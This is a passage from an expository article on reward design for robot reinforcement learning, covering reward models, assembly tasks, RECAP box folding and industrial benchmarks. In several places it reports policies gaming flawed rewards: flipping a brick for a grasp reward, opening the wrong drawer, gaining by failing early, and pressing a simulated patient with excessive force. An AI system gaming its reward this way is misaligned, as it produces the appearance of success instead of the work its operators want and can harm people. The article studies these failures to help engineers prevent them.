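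Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that Robometer has the same weakness. They asked a robot to open the middle one of several drawers and trained its policy in simulation on Robometer's scores. The success rate rose by 10 percentage points, but so did the rate of opening the wrong drawer. When they trained on the simulator's own record of completion instead, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2, which may be chance. They then tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

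| Training reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Anyone tracking only the success rate would have seen an improvement in every case. Robometer also looked accurate overall, because most failed attempts made little progress and were easy to recognise, but it could barely distinguish the wrong drawer from the right one.

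Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the new share of each outcome is proportional to

old share × e^(score/β)

where a larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. Suppose the starting policy opens the right drawer in 17% of runs and the wrong one in 14%, and achieves little in the other 69%. Give these outcomes scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and let β be 0.5. After training, the shares are 36%, 20% and 44%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores lower than success, because both gain at the expense of the runs that achieve little.

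This suggests a check before training. The engineer runs the starting policy, sorts the runs by outcome and compares the average score for each outcome. If a harmful outcome scores well above the runs it could replace, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three block arrangements would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

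The repair redraws the camera images so that every object not named in the instruction is back in its starting position, then scores the redrawn images. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer counts as progress. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real line the program would first have to know where every object was.

### Better ways to detect failures

One defence against a blocked view is to add cameras. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested reward models on 180 real runs of stacking, folding and clearing a desk. Existing reward models that used a single view judged fewer than 40% of the runs correctly, mainly because they lost track of hidden objects. The paper compares whole models, so it does not isolate the effect of a second camera. General models such as GPT-5 judged about 83% of the runs correctly, but often accepted near misses as successes.

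The reward also depends on how the program combines images over time. *WoVR+* (2026) uses classifiers that turn several camera views into a binary reward, and once they detect success, the reward stays on for the rest of the run. If such a classifier wrongly detected success in one image per thousand, independently, a run of 300 images would have a 26% chance of a false success. The grasp detector in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead requires a closed gripper and five detections of the object in a row, which prevents most brief errors but not those caused by a view that stays blocked.

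Contact and joint sensors don't depend on a camera's view. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied simulated runs that a robot's own check had wrongly marked as successes. In a task that involved passing a cube between two arms, joint velocities alone revealed 97% of these errors, because the failures changed the load on the arm. In a peg-insertion task, they revealed only 65%, while a camera image of the final position revealed 94%. Bedi considers the joint figures optimistic because the simulator had no sensor noise. Joint sensing seems better suited to detecting drops than wrong placements, where the arm may carry the same load as in a correct run.

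Weighing the bin could fix the light beam's miscounting, described earlier, but it would miss a wrong item of the right weight. There is also less evidence for weighing, because none of the systems described here used weight as a training reward. Herzog and colleagues weighed the waste only to evaluate the finished system.

The ZenRobotics experiment better supports downstream checks, since its camera photographed what the robot had delivered. Matching each result to the action that caused it is difficult. Kujala and colleagues kept the second belt clear between throws, so each photograph showed the result of one grasp. On a busy line, the plant would have to track every item, or it could penalize the policy for another robot's mistake.

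If conditions change during training, rewards can be misleading even with a good detector. Humanoid therefore runs the old policy in about 10% of episodes and compares the two policies' rewards over the same period. In one run, the new policy's reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy's reward rose just as much, so the training had not improved the policy.

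## Fitting parts together

Distance to the goal is a poor guide to progress in assembly. A tilted peg can jam a millimetre short of its seat, and a nut started at an angle can cross-thread, so that further turning only wedges it tighter. A designer can reward each stage, such as reaching, grasping and aligning, or reward only the finished assembly and help the robot achieve it in some other way.

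### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At first the reward was 1 for every step in which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then stack it.

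The team then rewarded the stages. At each step, the arm earned

- 0.125 if its fingers were around the brick,
- 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, or
- 1 if the bricks were stacked.

With these three reward levels, the arm learned to grasp fairly quickly but did not learn the rest of the task. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly between the levels, as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached its place on the other brick. Learning it this way took just under 10 million steps.

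Several earlier versions had failed, and one failure became well known. The grasping reward was based on the brick's height, because a brick can't be 3 cm above the table unless the arm is holding it. But the program mistakenly measured the height of the brick's underside, which can be raised by turning the brick over without lifting it. This was much easier than grasping, so the robot flipped the brick and received the grasping reward.

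*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made this a standard example of reward hacking, though it described the reward as depending on the height of the underside. A reader asked why the robot didn't then stack the upturned brick on the other one, which would have raised the underside further. Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so extra height earned no additional reward.

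The 2020 article suggests a fuller definition of "stacked", in which the brick's top face must also be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. That would improve the final reward. The grasping reward needs a smaller fix, such as measuring the height of the brick's lowest point, which stays on the table however the brick is turned.

In another version, any grasp earned the reward, so the robot grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In a third, lowering the brick ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began, so the robot held the brick in the air and never stacked it. With the final weights, the robot would earn more by stacking. If it goes ten steps without either reward, it loses 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, but it then earns 0.75 more per step than it did by holding the brick, so it is ahead after four steps. However,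 a learner that has never completed a stack has experienced only the loss.

### Starting near the finish

Popov and his co-authors also got the single reward to work by changing where episodes began. They ran an already trained controller for a random number of steps, then let the learner take over. In some episodes this left the brick almost in place, so a small movement earned the reward. Once the learner could finish from there, it could learn to finish from slightly earlier states, and so on back to the start. All ten learners mastered the full task within 1 million steps, a tenth of what the staged reward had needed.

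A simpler version, which started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, was not enough for learning with the single reward. The method also needs a source of successful runs. Popov and colleagues suggest that a person could supply them, but in this experiment they came from a policy that had already learned the task. The saving therefore doesn't account for the training of that policy.

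### One reward for twenty assemblies

*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for successful runs. It used a simulated task board from NIST, the US standards agency, with 20 parts to fit, including pegs, rods, gears, nuts and electrical connectors. Some are only 4 mm across, and some fit with no clearance at all. A single policy learned all 20 tasks without demonstrations or prescribed stages. It receives the shapes of the parts as points on their surfaces, with no label for the task.

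The reward at each step is

r = (1 if the part is within 1 mm of its final position, otherwise 0) − c(‖a‖² + ‖q̇‖² + ‖τ‖²)

where a is the action, q̇ the joint speeds, τ the joint torques and c a small constant. Success ends the episode. The second term discourages violent movements and carries no information about progress, so a peg that has jammed 2 mm from its seat earns no more than a peg lying on the table.

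Even with this reward, people could disagree about what "finished" means. An M4 nut advances 0.7 mm per turn, so a tolerance of 1 mm can accept a nut that still needs a full turn. The reward also doesn't measure tightness, so a plant that needs a nut tightened to a given torque would have to add a torque measurement.

An episode also ends if a joint exceeds its speed or torque limit, with no separate penalty. In principle, a policy could break a limit to avoid the remaining control penalties in a hopeless attempt, much as the packing robot could drop an item far from the box. The paper reports no such behavior, presumably because the control penalties are small compared with the reward for success.

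Before training, the team saved a large set of starting states for every task. In some the part lies loose, in others the gripper already holds it, and in others it is nearly in place or partly assembled. These are only situations, with no actions to imitate. The program records how often the policy has recently succeeded from each state, p, and picks states in proportion to

ε + √(p(1 − p))

where a small ε keeps every state in use. The square root is 0.5 for a state that the policy solves half the time, and about 0.1 for one that it solves 99% or 1% of the time. Most practice therefore goes to states at the edge of what the policy can do. As the *AlphaNIST* project page explains, progress on one state can make another solvable, and the weights then shift.

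The team compared this reward with one that added payments for moving the gripper close to the part and for turning the part to its final orientation. It tried both rewards with one policy for all the tasks and with a separate policy for each:

| Reward | One shared policy | Twenty separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Finished assembly only | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| With reaching and alignment | 17.8% | 78.3% |

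With the binary reward, the separate policies failed almost completely on three tasks with 4 mm parts, mainly because they could not reliably pick them up. On the other 17 tasks they averaged about 96%. The shared policy learned all 20, perhaps because learning to grasp larger parts helped it grasp small ones. It also trained in 410 GPU-hours, compared with about 16,100 for the separate policies.

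The 17.8% is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added terms favour different partial solutions for different shapes. How an episode ends may also matter. The two added terms each have a weight of 0.01. If each can reach 1 before weighting, a robot that holds an aligned part without inserting it earns up to 0.02 per step, or 7.5 over the 375 steps of a 15-second run. With a discount factor of 0.99, that total is still worth about 2, whereas inserting the part earns 1 and ends the episode. This can't be the whole explanation, because the separate policies finished 78.3% of their assemblies with the same terms. But the terms are not potential-based, so there is no guarantee that inserting the part earns more than holding it.

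The comparison is therefore evidence against one staged reward with one pair of weights, and other results from the same paper are more favorable to it. When each task had its own policy, the added terms raised success at threading the M4 nut from at most 0.3% to 45%, so they might be useful in a plant that has a single tiny part to fit. More experience also narrowed the gap. In a separate evaluation with 256,000 parallel simulations instead of 64,000, the shared policy reached 77.4% with the added terms and 97.4% without them. At that scale, choosing the starting states uniformly cut the binary reward's result to 84.3%.

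The team also trained policies to fit up to ten parts in one run, in any order. The policies received the success reward only when every part was in place at once. With ten parts, they succeeded 84% of the time, which works out to about 98.3% per part if success on each part was independent. In one run, the policy moved a distant USB connector closer, fitted a rod, and then came back to insert the connector.

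The single reward also solved the problem of bad grasps, which the brick-stacking robot had. When the policy picks up a peg by the middle, it drops the peg and grasps it again near one end, leaving enough exposed to insert. A grasp that can't lead to insertion earns no reward, so the policy learns to regrasp.

All of this happened in simulation. The 98.2% success rate covers every kind of starting state, including partly assembled ones, so it is not the rate for parts picked up from the table. The simulated robot has the real arm's speed and torque limits, but the experiments do not show how the policy would perform with camera errors, delays or contact forces that differ from the simulator's. The team plans to test it on a physical board.

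### Limiting force on a real arm

AlphaNIST's reward penalises torque in the joints but has no term for the force between the parts, which on a real robot can make a part slip in the gripper or break. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained policies in simulation with such a term and ran them on a real arm. The penalty is

−β × max(0, F − F_max)

where F is the contact force, F_max the limit and β a weight. Contact below the limit carries no penalty. This matters because the robot may know the position of the hole only to within 5 mm and has to feel its way in. A penalty on every contact could teach it to stay away from the part altogether, as happened with the button-pressing arm. The limit varies during training and the policy receives it as an input, so an engineer can change it later without retraining.

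The rest of the reward is staged. The robot earns more as the parts come closer to their final arrangement, plus one bonus for centring the held part on the other and another for success. The team ran 45 real trials for each result below, at the same controller stiffness:

| Task | With force penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm peg | 84% | 71% |
| Gear | 98% | 73% |
| M16 nut | 69% | Nut always slipped from the gripper |

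The difference for the peg could be due to chance, but the difference for the gear is too large for that. The average force in the peg trials also fell from 10.7 to 5.5 newtons. The penalty for force didn't reduce success here, because pushing too hard was one of the ways to fail.

Some parts do need force, such as a snap-fit buckle that required 15 newtons to close. Noseworthy and colleagues started with a force limit of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 after each attempt that the policy did not recognise as a success. The buckle closed in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt, when the limit was 17.5 newtons. But with a high limit from the start and more varied starting positions, four of ten trials failed because the buckle slipped in the gripper. A limit that is low during alignment and high afterwards would probably suit this task better than a fixed one.

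Raising the limit automatically works only if the policy can detect when it has succeeded. The policy therefore has an extra output a, between 0 and 1, and receives a penalty of |a − y| at every step, where y is 1 if the parts are assembled and 0 if not. The simulator supplies y during training. The penalty can also encourage useful checks, such as pulling up on a nut to see if it has caught the thread.

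The output is not quite a measure of confidence. If the true chance of success is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a = p + a(1 − 2p)

which is lowest at a = 1 whenever p is above 50%, and at a = 0 whenever it is below. The ideal output is therefore a plain yes or no. On the real arm, every peg that the policy declared finished was in its hole, but only 74% of the nuts it declared finished had caught the thread. A threaded nut and a loose one differ in height by a fraction of a millimetre.

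### A success detector learned from images

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained on real robots from the start, so they had no simulator to detect when a part was in place. Their system, HIL-SERL, uses an image classifier instead. To collect its training data, a person steers the arm for about five minutes, producing about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. The robot earns a positive reward when the classifier detects success and zero otherwise, apart from a small penalty on gripper actions in tasks that involve grasping.

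The classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate, but one that always predicted "unfinished" would have been right 83% of the time, because there were five unfinished examples for every finished one. The team collected extra examples where a classifier gave false positives or false negatives.

The reward has no term for contact force, although slightly too much force can tilt a memory card in the gripper. The controller beneath the policy limits the commands it will follow during contact, which keeps random exploration safe. After the robot assembled a computer motherboard with its trained policies, the computer started up, so training had evidently not ruined the components.

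For most tasks, training began with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person took over with a hand-held controller whenever the robot got stuck. After one to two and a half hours, the robot could insert memory cards, solid-state drives and USB connectors, succeeding in all 100 trials of each task. It took six hours to learn to fit a timing belt over two pulleys, and again succeeded in all 100 trials.

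Without human demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks on which the team tested this. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted 48% of memory cards and never fitted a car dashboard panel. Corrections have to be short, because if the person keeps taking over for long stretches that end in success, the learner overestimates how good its situation is, and training can become unstable.

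Discounting made the robot faster than imitation alone would have. It inserted a memory card in 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 seconds for a policy that imitated a similar amount of human guidance. With a discount factor of 0.97 per step and ten steps a second, a reward after 4.8 seconds is worth about 2.9 times as much as one after 8.3 seconds.

Luo and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted when it was fully in its slot but the latch had not locked, so the robot could easily pull it out and practise again. In a factory, the card would need to be locked, which takes an extra push after the policy finishes. A successor, *ReF-HIL* (2026), keeps the 20 demonstrations and the human corrections but changes how the learner estimates the value of actions close to those people chose. Its five tasks on a real arm include precision assembly and handling soft objects.

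None of these systems learned an assembly from a single reward alone. The brick-stacking robot and AlphaNIST also had starting states close to the finish, and HIL-SERL had help from a person. In effect, the designers put their knowledge of the task into the training, where a mistake mostly wastes time, instead of the reward, where a mistake can lead the robot to flip a brick. A plant that can't provide such starting states or a person's attention may still need to reward each stage of the assembly.

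### Rewards written by a language model

Popov's team found its mistakes by watching the robot and rewriting the reward. The methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares hand this trial and error to a language model. The paper, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD, which breaks the methods into a common loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions in Python.
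2. A program checks that the code runs. Some methods also check that the new reward scores earlier successful runs above failed ones.
3. The system trains a policy on each reward function.
4. It scores each policy, either with the benchmark's own measure or by showing video frames to a model that can read images.
5. It usually keeps the best reward function and sends the results to the language model, which revises the code.

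Most of BIRD's searches ran five rounds of eight reward functions, which meant training 40 policies, typically for a million steps each. At ten steps a second, this would take about 46 days on a real robot. The search therefore depends on a simulator, and any error in the simulator affects every score the language model receives.

BIRD includes 14 published methods, and the researchers compared six of them with the same language model, mostly with equal amounts of training. REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and the other five methods were hard to rank.

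The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest under its own reward during training, instead of the last version;
- summarising the results before giving them to the language model;
- ranking reward functions by how often the policy completed the task;
- letting the language model see the previous four turns of its conversation.

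With 30 choices and 95% intervals, slightly less than one useless choice would appear helpful by chance on average, so one of the four may be luck. Still, the researchers built two new methods by adding a few simple choices to an existing method, and the new methods ranked first and second overall. They had tuned the combination of choices on only four tasks, including inserting a peg from the side, and the ranking held when they excluded those tasks.

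Peg insertion was also one of three tasks where revising the reward over several rounds worked better than writing 16 reward functions at once. On the other seven tasks, the number of rounds made little difference. Feedback seems to help most when the first attempts don't solve the task.

The revisions did not bring the code closer to what a person would have written. The researchers measured the distance between each generated reward and the benchmark's own reward, using a method that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on ten manipulation tasks, the distance grew significantly in 10 of 40 combinations of method and task and shrank in one. Closeness to the benchmark's reward also didn't predict success. An engineer therefore has to judge a generated reward by what the policy does, rather than by how much the reward resembles a trusted one.

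The itch-scratching policy that pressed on a simulated patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons got a high score. But it did badly on a second reward, which was meant to reflect the patient's preferences and was not used in the search. For comparison, the FORGE policy's peak force when inserting a peg averaged about 13 newtons.

In the paper's small human study, two of its authors rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings of whether the robot had completed the task matched the benchmark's scores fairly well on tabletop tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 on patient-care tasks, partly because the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching its target.

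An AI judge agreed with the scores about as well as people did on poor and middling policies, but its average error almost doubled on the best ones, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would be a serious problem in assembly, where a fully seated connector can look much like one that is a millimetre short.

BIRD tested only simulated robots, so it gives no evidence about conveyors or chemical reactors. One of the methods it includes, DrEureka, was designed to transfer policies from simulation to real robots. It prompts the language model to write rewards that favor stable, smooth motion. It then finds how far the simulator's physics can change before the policy fails, and uses those ranges for further training.

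The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project closer to factory work in which coding agents run the robots' training. Experience with inserting pins helped the agents slot graphics processors into a motherboard with real arms. On another test, Push-T, all three agents solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

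## Folding boxes in a factory with one penalty for a failed attempt

A robot can take ten minutes to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and stack it. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a general robot model that now folds boxes for real packaging in a factory. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company improved the model using the model's own successes and failures. People judge each attempt a success or a failure, and the reward depends only on that label and the number of steps taken, not on completing individual stages.

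If the attempt ends at step T, the reward at step t is

- 0 if t = T and the attempt succeeded
- −C if t = T and the attempt failed
- −1 at every other step

Rewards are not discounted, so a successful attempt has a return of minus the number of steps it took. An attempt that fails after the same number of steps has a return lower by C.

### How large C has to be

Amin and colleagues describe C only as a large constant that gives failed attempts low values, but the formula implies a minimum. An attempt that succeeds after n steps has a return of −n, and one that fails after k steps has a return of −k − C. If C is larger than the number of steps in the time limit, even an almost immediate failure has a lower return than a success that uses the whole limit.

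The box task has a limit of 600 seconds, and the robot's controller sends 50 commands a second. If each command counts as a step, the failure penalty C has to be above 30,000. With C = 10,000, ruining the box immediately would score −10,000, while folding it properly in five minutes would score −15,000.

This minimum is enough only if the robot is sure to succeed by carrying on. Suppose it needs n more steps and then succeeds with probability p. Carrying on returns −n − (1 − p)C on average, and failing now returns −C, so carrying on is better only if

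C > n/p

If a robot succeeds in one attempt out of ten and takes the full 600 seconds each time, the failure penalty C must be above 300,000. Otherwise, the robot's best policy is to fail as soon as possible.

C also sets how much time the robot should spend on avoiding failures. With C = 30,000, cutting the failure rate by one percentage point is worth 300 extra steps, or six seconds, per attempt. If a plant only counts good boxes per hour, the same improvement is worth less, about 3.3 seconds at 90% success and five minutes per attempt. But if a failed box also wastes material or a worker's time, six seconds may be too little.

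### From success labels to a better policy

Physical Intelligence calls its method RECAP. It starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The company had trained this one on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. For each new task, the model first imitates demonstrations of that task, and then goes through one or more rounds of practice:

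1. The robots attempt the task, and people label the results. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
2. A second, smaller network, the *value function*, learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. In a successful attempt, the correct answer is minus the number of steps left. In a failed one, it is a large negative number.
3. A program uses these predictions to estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. This difference is the action's *advantage*.
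4. The program marks actions with an advantage above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative.
5. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input.

While the robot works, the extra input is normally kept at "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that turned out better than expected.

To calculate the advantage in step 3, the program looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second:

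advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value 50 steps later − value now

Suppose the value function predicts that the box needs another 6,000 steps. If it predicts 5,950 one second (50 steps) later, the robot has progressed as expected and the advantage is −50 − 5,950 + 6,000 = 0. If it predicts 5,900 instead, the robot is a second ahead of the earlier prediction and the advantage is +50. If a flap springs open and the prediction rises to 6,500, the advantage is −550. Because the value function has learned from other attempts what an open flap usually leads to, training can use one label for a whole attempt to evaluate thousands of actions separately.

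The team normally sets the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own attempts count as positive. They lowered that share to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where imitation had produced a reliable but slow policy.

An example shows how far one round can move the policy. Suppose the robot folds a flap with its left arm 80% of the time and its right arm 20% of the time, and that 30% of the left-arm folds and 80% of the right-arm folds count as positive. Of every 100 folds, 40 are then positive, 24 with the left arm and 16 with the right. Given the extra input for positive actions, the policy will therefore use the right arm 40% of the time, twice as often as before. While the robot runs, the program can enlarge this shift by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without that input. A moderate setting would raise the right arm's share to 64% in this example.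 The team found that high settings can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

After each round, the team retrains both networks from their original pre-trained versions on all the data collected for the task so far. The team found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

### Where the human corrections come in

When an operator takes over, the program marks all of the operator's actions as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that the operator always makes good corrections. The rest of the attempt can also go into the training data, with the usual labels based on the advantage.

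Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not discover on its own. They don't expect operators to improve finer points such as speed, because taking over disrupts the movement and the quality of the corrections varies. If operators often rescue badly folded boxes, the value function could also become too optimistic about them, a problem that long corrections can cause in HIL-SERL.

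### What the robots learned

All the practice took place on real robots with two arms, simple grippers and three cameras.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts used for practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 s | Two rounds, each with 600 autonomous and 360 corrected | Throughput doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 corrected | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
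| Fold varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 corrected | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 autonomous | Throughput up by 50% |

Throughput here means successful attempts per hour. (An appendix calls the 600 autonomous box attempts "demonstrations", which is probably a slip.)

After two rounds, the box robot succeeded about 90% of the time at folding and about 90% at labelling. Placing the finished box on the stack caused more of the remaining failures. The success rate rose after the first round but throughput fell, so the robot must have become more careful and slower before it became faster. Someone who judged the method only by boxes per hour after the first round would have concluded that it did not work.

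The espresso task has a stricter definition of failure. The robot has to grind the beans, press the grounds into a filter holder, lock the holder into the machine, extract the coffee and serve it. Dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee counts as a failure even if the robot then finishes in time. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Practice on the first three tasks included human corrections, so those gains may not come from reinforcement learning alone. The T-shirts and shorts are better evidence for reinforcement learning, because that robot practised without corrections. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made it faster. Amin and colleagues also tested two established learning methods on the same data. One imitates actions in proportion to their advantage, and the other, PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Both had much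 lower throughput than RECAP.

In another experiment, the team tried to remove one error. The starting policy often folded an orange T-shirt with its collar facing down, so the team laid the shirt out in a way that tended to cause this and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper presents this as learning without human corrections, but its appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning alone.

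### What a single label hides

Most of the box robot's failures were timeouts, which waste time but may leave a usable box. An attempt is marked as a failure in the same way if the robot crushes the box, or if it folds and labels the box correctly but can't find the box's place in the crate.

Under the exact formula, a timeout scores worse than dropping the filter holder. The espresso task has a limit of 10,000 steps, so a timeout returns −10,000 − C, while a drop that ends the attempt after 20 seconds returns only −1,000 − C. A robot that no longer has time to finish would therefore improve its score by dropping the holder. In practice the difference may be smaller, because the value function learns to predict some large negative value for every failed attempt, but nothing in the reward makes a drop worse than a timeout.

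A separate penalty for drops would fix the ranking if it exceeded the timeout penalty by at least 10,000, plus an amount for the damage. Ten minutes of cleanup would add another 30,000 steps. The information would be easy to collect, because the people who judge the attempts already rate several aspects of quality, and the team then merges these ratings into one label.

A larger penalty might still do little to prevent rare accidents, because the policy learns only whether each action was labelled positive or negative. Suppose that pouring quickly saves two seconds, or 100 steps, but causes a spill one time in a hundred. With C = 30,000, spills add an average penalty of about 300 steps per pour, so the robot should pour slowly. But if a spill happens within the second that the program looks ahead, the other 99 quick pours all look better than expected. Those 99 are labelled positive and only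 the spill negative, so training favours the quick pour. Raising C to 3 million would make the calculated result of the spill much worse, but its label would be the same.

The method therefore suits mistakes that a robot makes often, like leaving the collar facing down. A rare mistake that breaks something needs another safeguard, such as a limit on pouring speed.

### A supermarket robot that stopped after one bag

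In 2026, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, adapted RECAP to a much smaller project. Their humanoid robot takes bags of crisps from a box on a trolley, turns to a shelf and puts them there, in a replica of a supermarket. They had 81 demonstrations and, over two rounds, 116 autonomous attempts, of which 75 failed. They tested each version of the policy 50 times:

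| Policy | Success | Time per bag | Most bags in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 32% | 24.3 s | 4 |
| After one round of RECAP | 42% | 22.4 s | 1 |
| After two rounds | 22% | 21.1 s | 1 |

The rise to 42% could easily be chance. The fall to 22% is less likely to be chance, though with 50 tests it is still borderline. Sala Sisó and colleagues suspect that the robot's own attempts crowded out the human demonstrations, which covered a wider range of situations. They recommend keeping a fixed share of demonstrations in the data.

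The result in the last column has a clearer explanation. Both refined policies tended to stop after one bag, and the team had to command the robot back to its starting pose. To restock a second bag, the robot has to turn back to the trolley, but the value function gives its highest value when a bag reaches the shelf and lower values to the poses on the way back. Turning back therefore has a low advantage, so it is labeled negative and the policy learns to avoid it. A plant would need to define the episode differently, for instance by counting the return as part of the task, or label the return movements as positive.

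The size of the failure penalty may have been another problem. The study uses the same reward as Physical Intelligence, with C = 80. The robot acts 25 times a second, so if each action is one step, a failure lowers the return by as much as 3.2 seconds of work. A successful bag takes about 600 steps, so dropping it immediately would earn a much higher return than shelving it. The value function would also give roughly the same value to a bag about to fall and a bag three seconds from the shelf.

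The recorded attempts suggest the same. Successful ones averaged 40 seconds (some included several bags) and failed ones 24 seconds, which gives average returns of about −1,000 and −670. The study did not test other values of C, so we can't tell from it whether this contributed to the fall in the second round. Its reward may also count several of the robot's actions as one step, which would make the penalty more adequate.

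### How reliable factory robots are now

A 90% success rate is low for a production line, and some robots reportedly do much better on simpler jobs. In June 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot broadcast six days of work by its humanoid robots at a tablet factory in Nanchang. According to AGIBOT (2026), the robots worked for more than 64 hours in the quality-inspection section and completed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%, while the line produced 17,625 pieces. That rate implies about six failed tasks. The company does not define a failed task, so an error that the robot or a worker corrected may not count as one.

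AgiBot's statement about this result also doesn't mention reinforcement learning. An earlier company release carried by AAP describes the robots placing tablets into test fixtures and sorting the finished units from the defective ones. This job differs greatly from folding cardboard because the tablets are rigid and the fixtures stay the same. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the first AgiBot workstation took about four months to go live, and later copies took one to two weeks.

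AgiBot does credit reinforcement learning for the results of an earlier pilot. The Robot Report describes that pilot as the company's first use of the technique on an active production line. AgiBot says its robots learned new skills there within tens of minutes, and I-Connect007 repeats the company's claim of a 100% task completion rate over extended operation. That rate is hard to compare with the 99.99% without the number of attempts.

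*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's general robot model in November 2026. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes Google DeepMind's trials of the model on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz car plants, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, and succeeded 96% of the time. If that rate applies to single brackets, a set of ten would be complete only 66% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line, and calls the work a proof of concept.

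凤凰网 attributes the 96% to two models working together, one that follows the overall job and one that moves the arms and hands, and not to reinforcement learning. The same model's results on harder movements vary widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and placing it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had never managed to close the lid or sweep up the rubbish.

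## Wear and inaction in a simulated industrial machine

Wear is harder for a person to label than a failure such as a crushed box or a dropped filter holder, because it builds up over thousands of ordinary movements, none of which is a mistake. A reward can include wear only if something measures it at every step.

*A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) describes in full a simulator called the Industrial Benchmark. Its designers, most of them at Siemens, combined features they had met in real industrial control, such as delays, noise and effects that no sensor measures, rather than copying any one machine.

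### Three controls and a hidden runaway

The policy adjusts three controls, called velocity, gain and shift, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In one step it can change velocity by at most 1, gain by 10 and shift by 5.75. A fourth number, the load, comes from outside, like the power demanded from a plant or the wind speed at a turbine. (The benchmark calls it the "setpoint", although no control has to match it.) The reward at each step is

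−consumption − 3 × fatigue

Consumption depends mainly on an operating cost,

exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g)/100)

where p is the load, v the velocity and g the gain. A change in this cost reaches consumption only five to nine steps later, blurred over those steps. Fatigue starts from a basic value of

30,000/(5v + 100) − 0.01g²

or zero if that is negative. Slowing the machine therefore saves energy but increases fatigue.

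Between a third and nearly all of the basic fatigue counts in the reward, depending on hidden variables that fluctuate at random. If one of these variables reaches 1.2, it starts to grow by 10% a step, and the share jumps to about 94% and stays there until the policy moves the controls far enough to reset the variable.

Shift can add up to 31 to consumption or subtract up to 25, and its best value keeps changing. Holding shift in a "safe zone" is a decent compromise, but keeping it far to one side eventually leads to the highest penalty. The designers built the benchmark so that the best policy never settles on a fixed setting.

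### A reward accused of encouraging inaction

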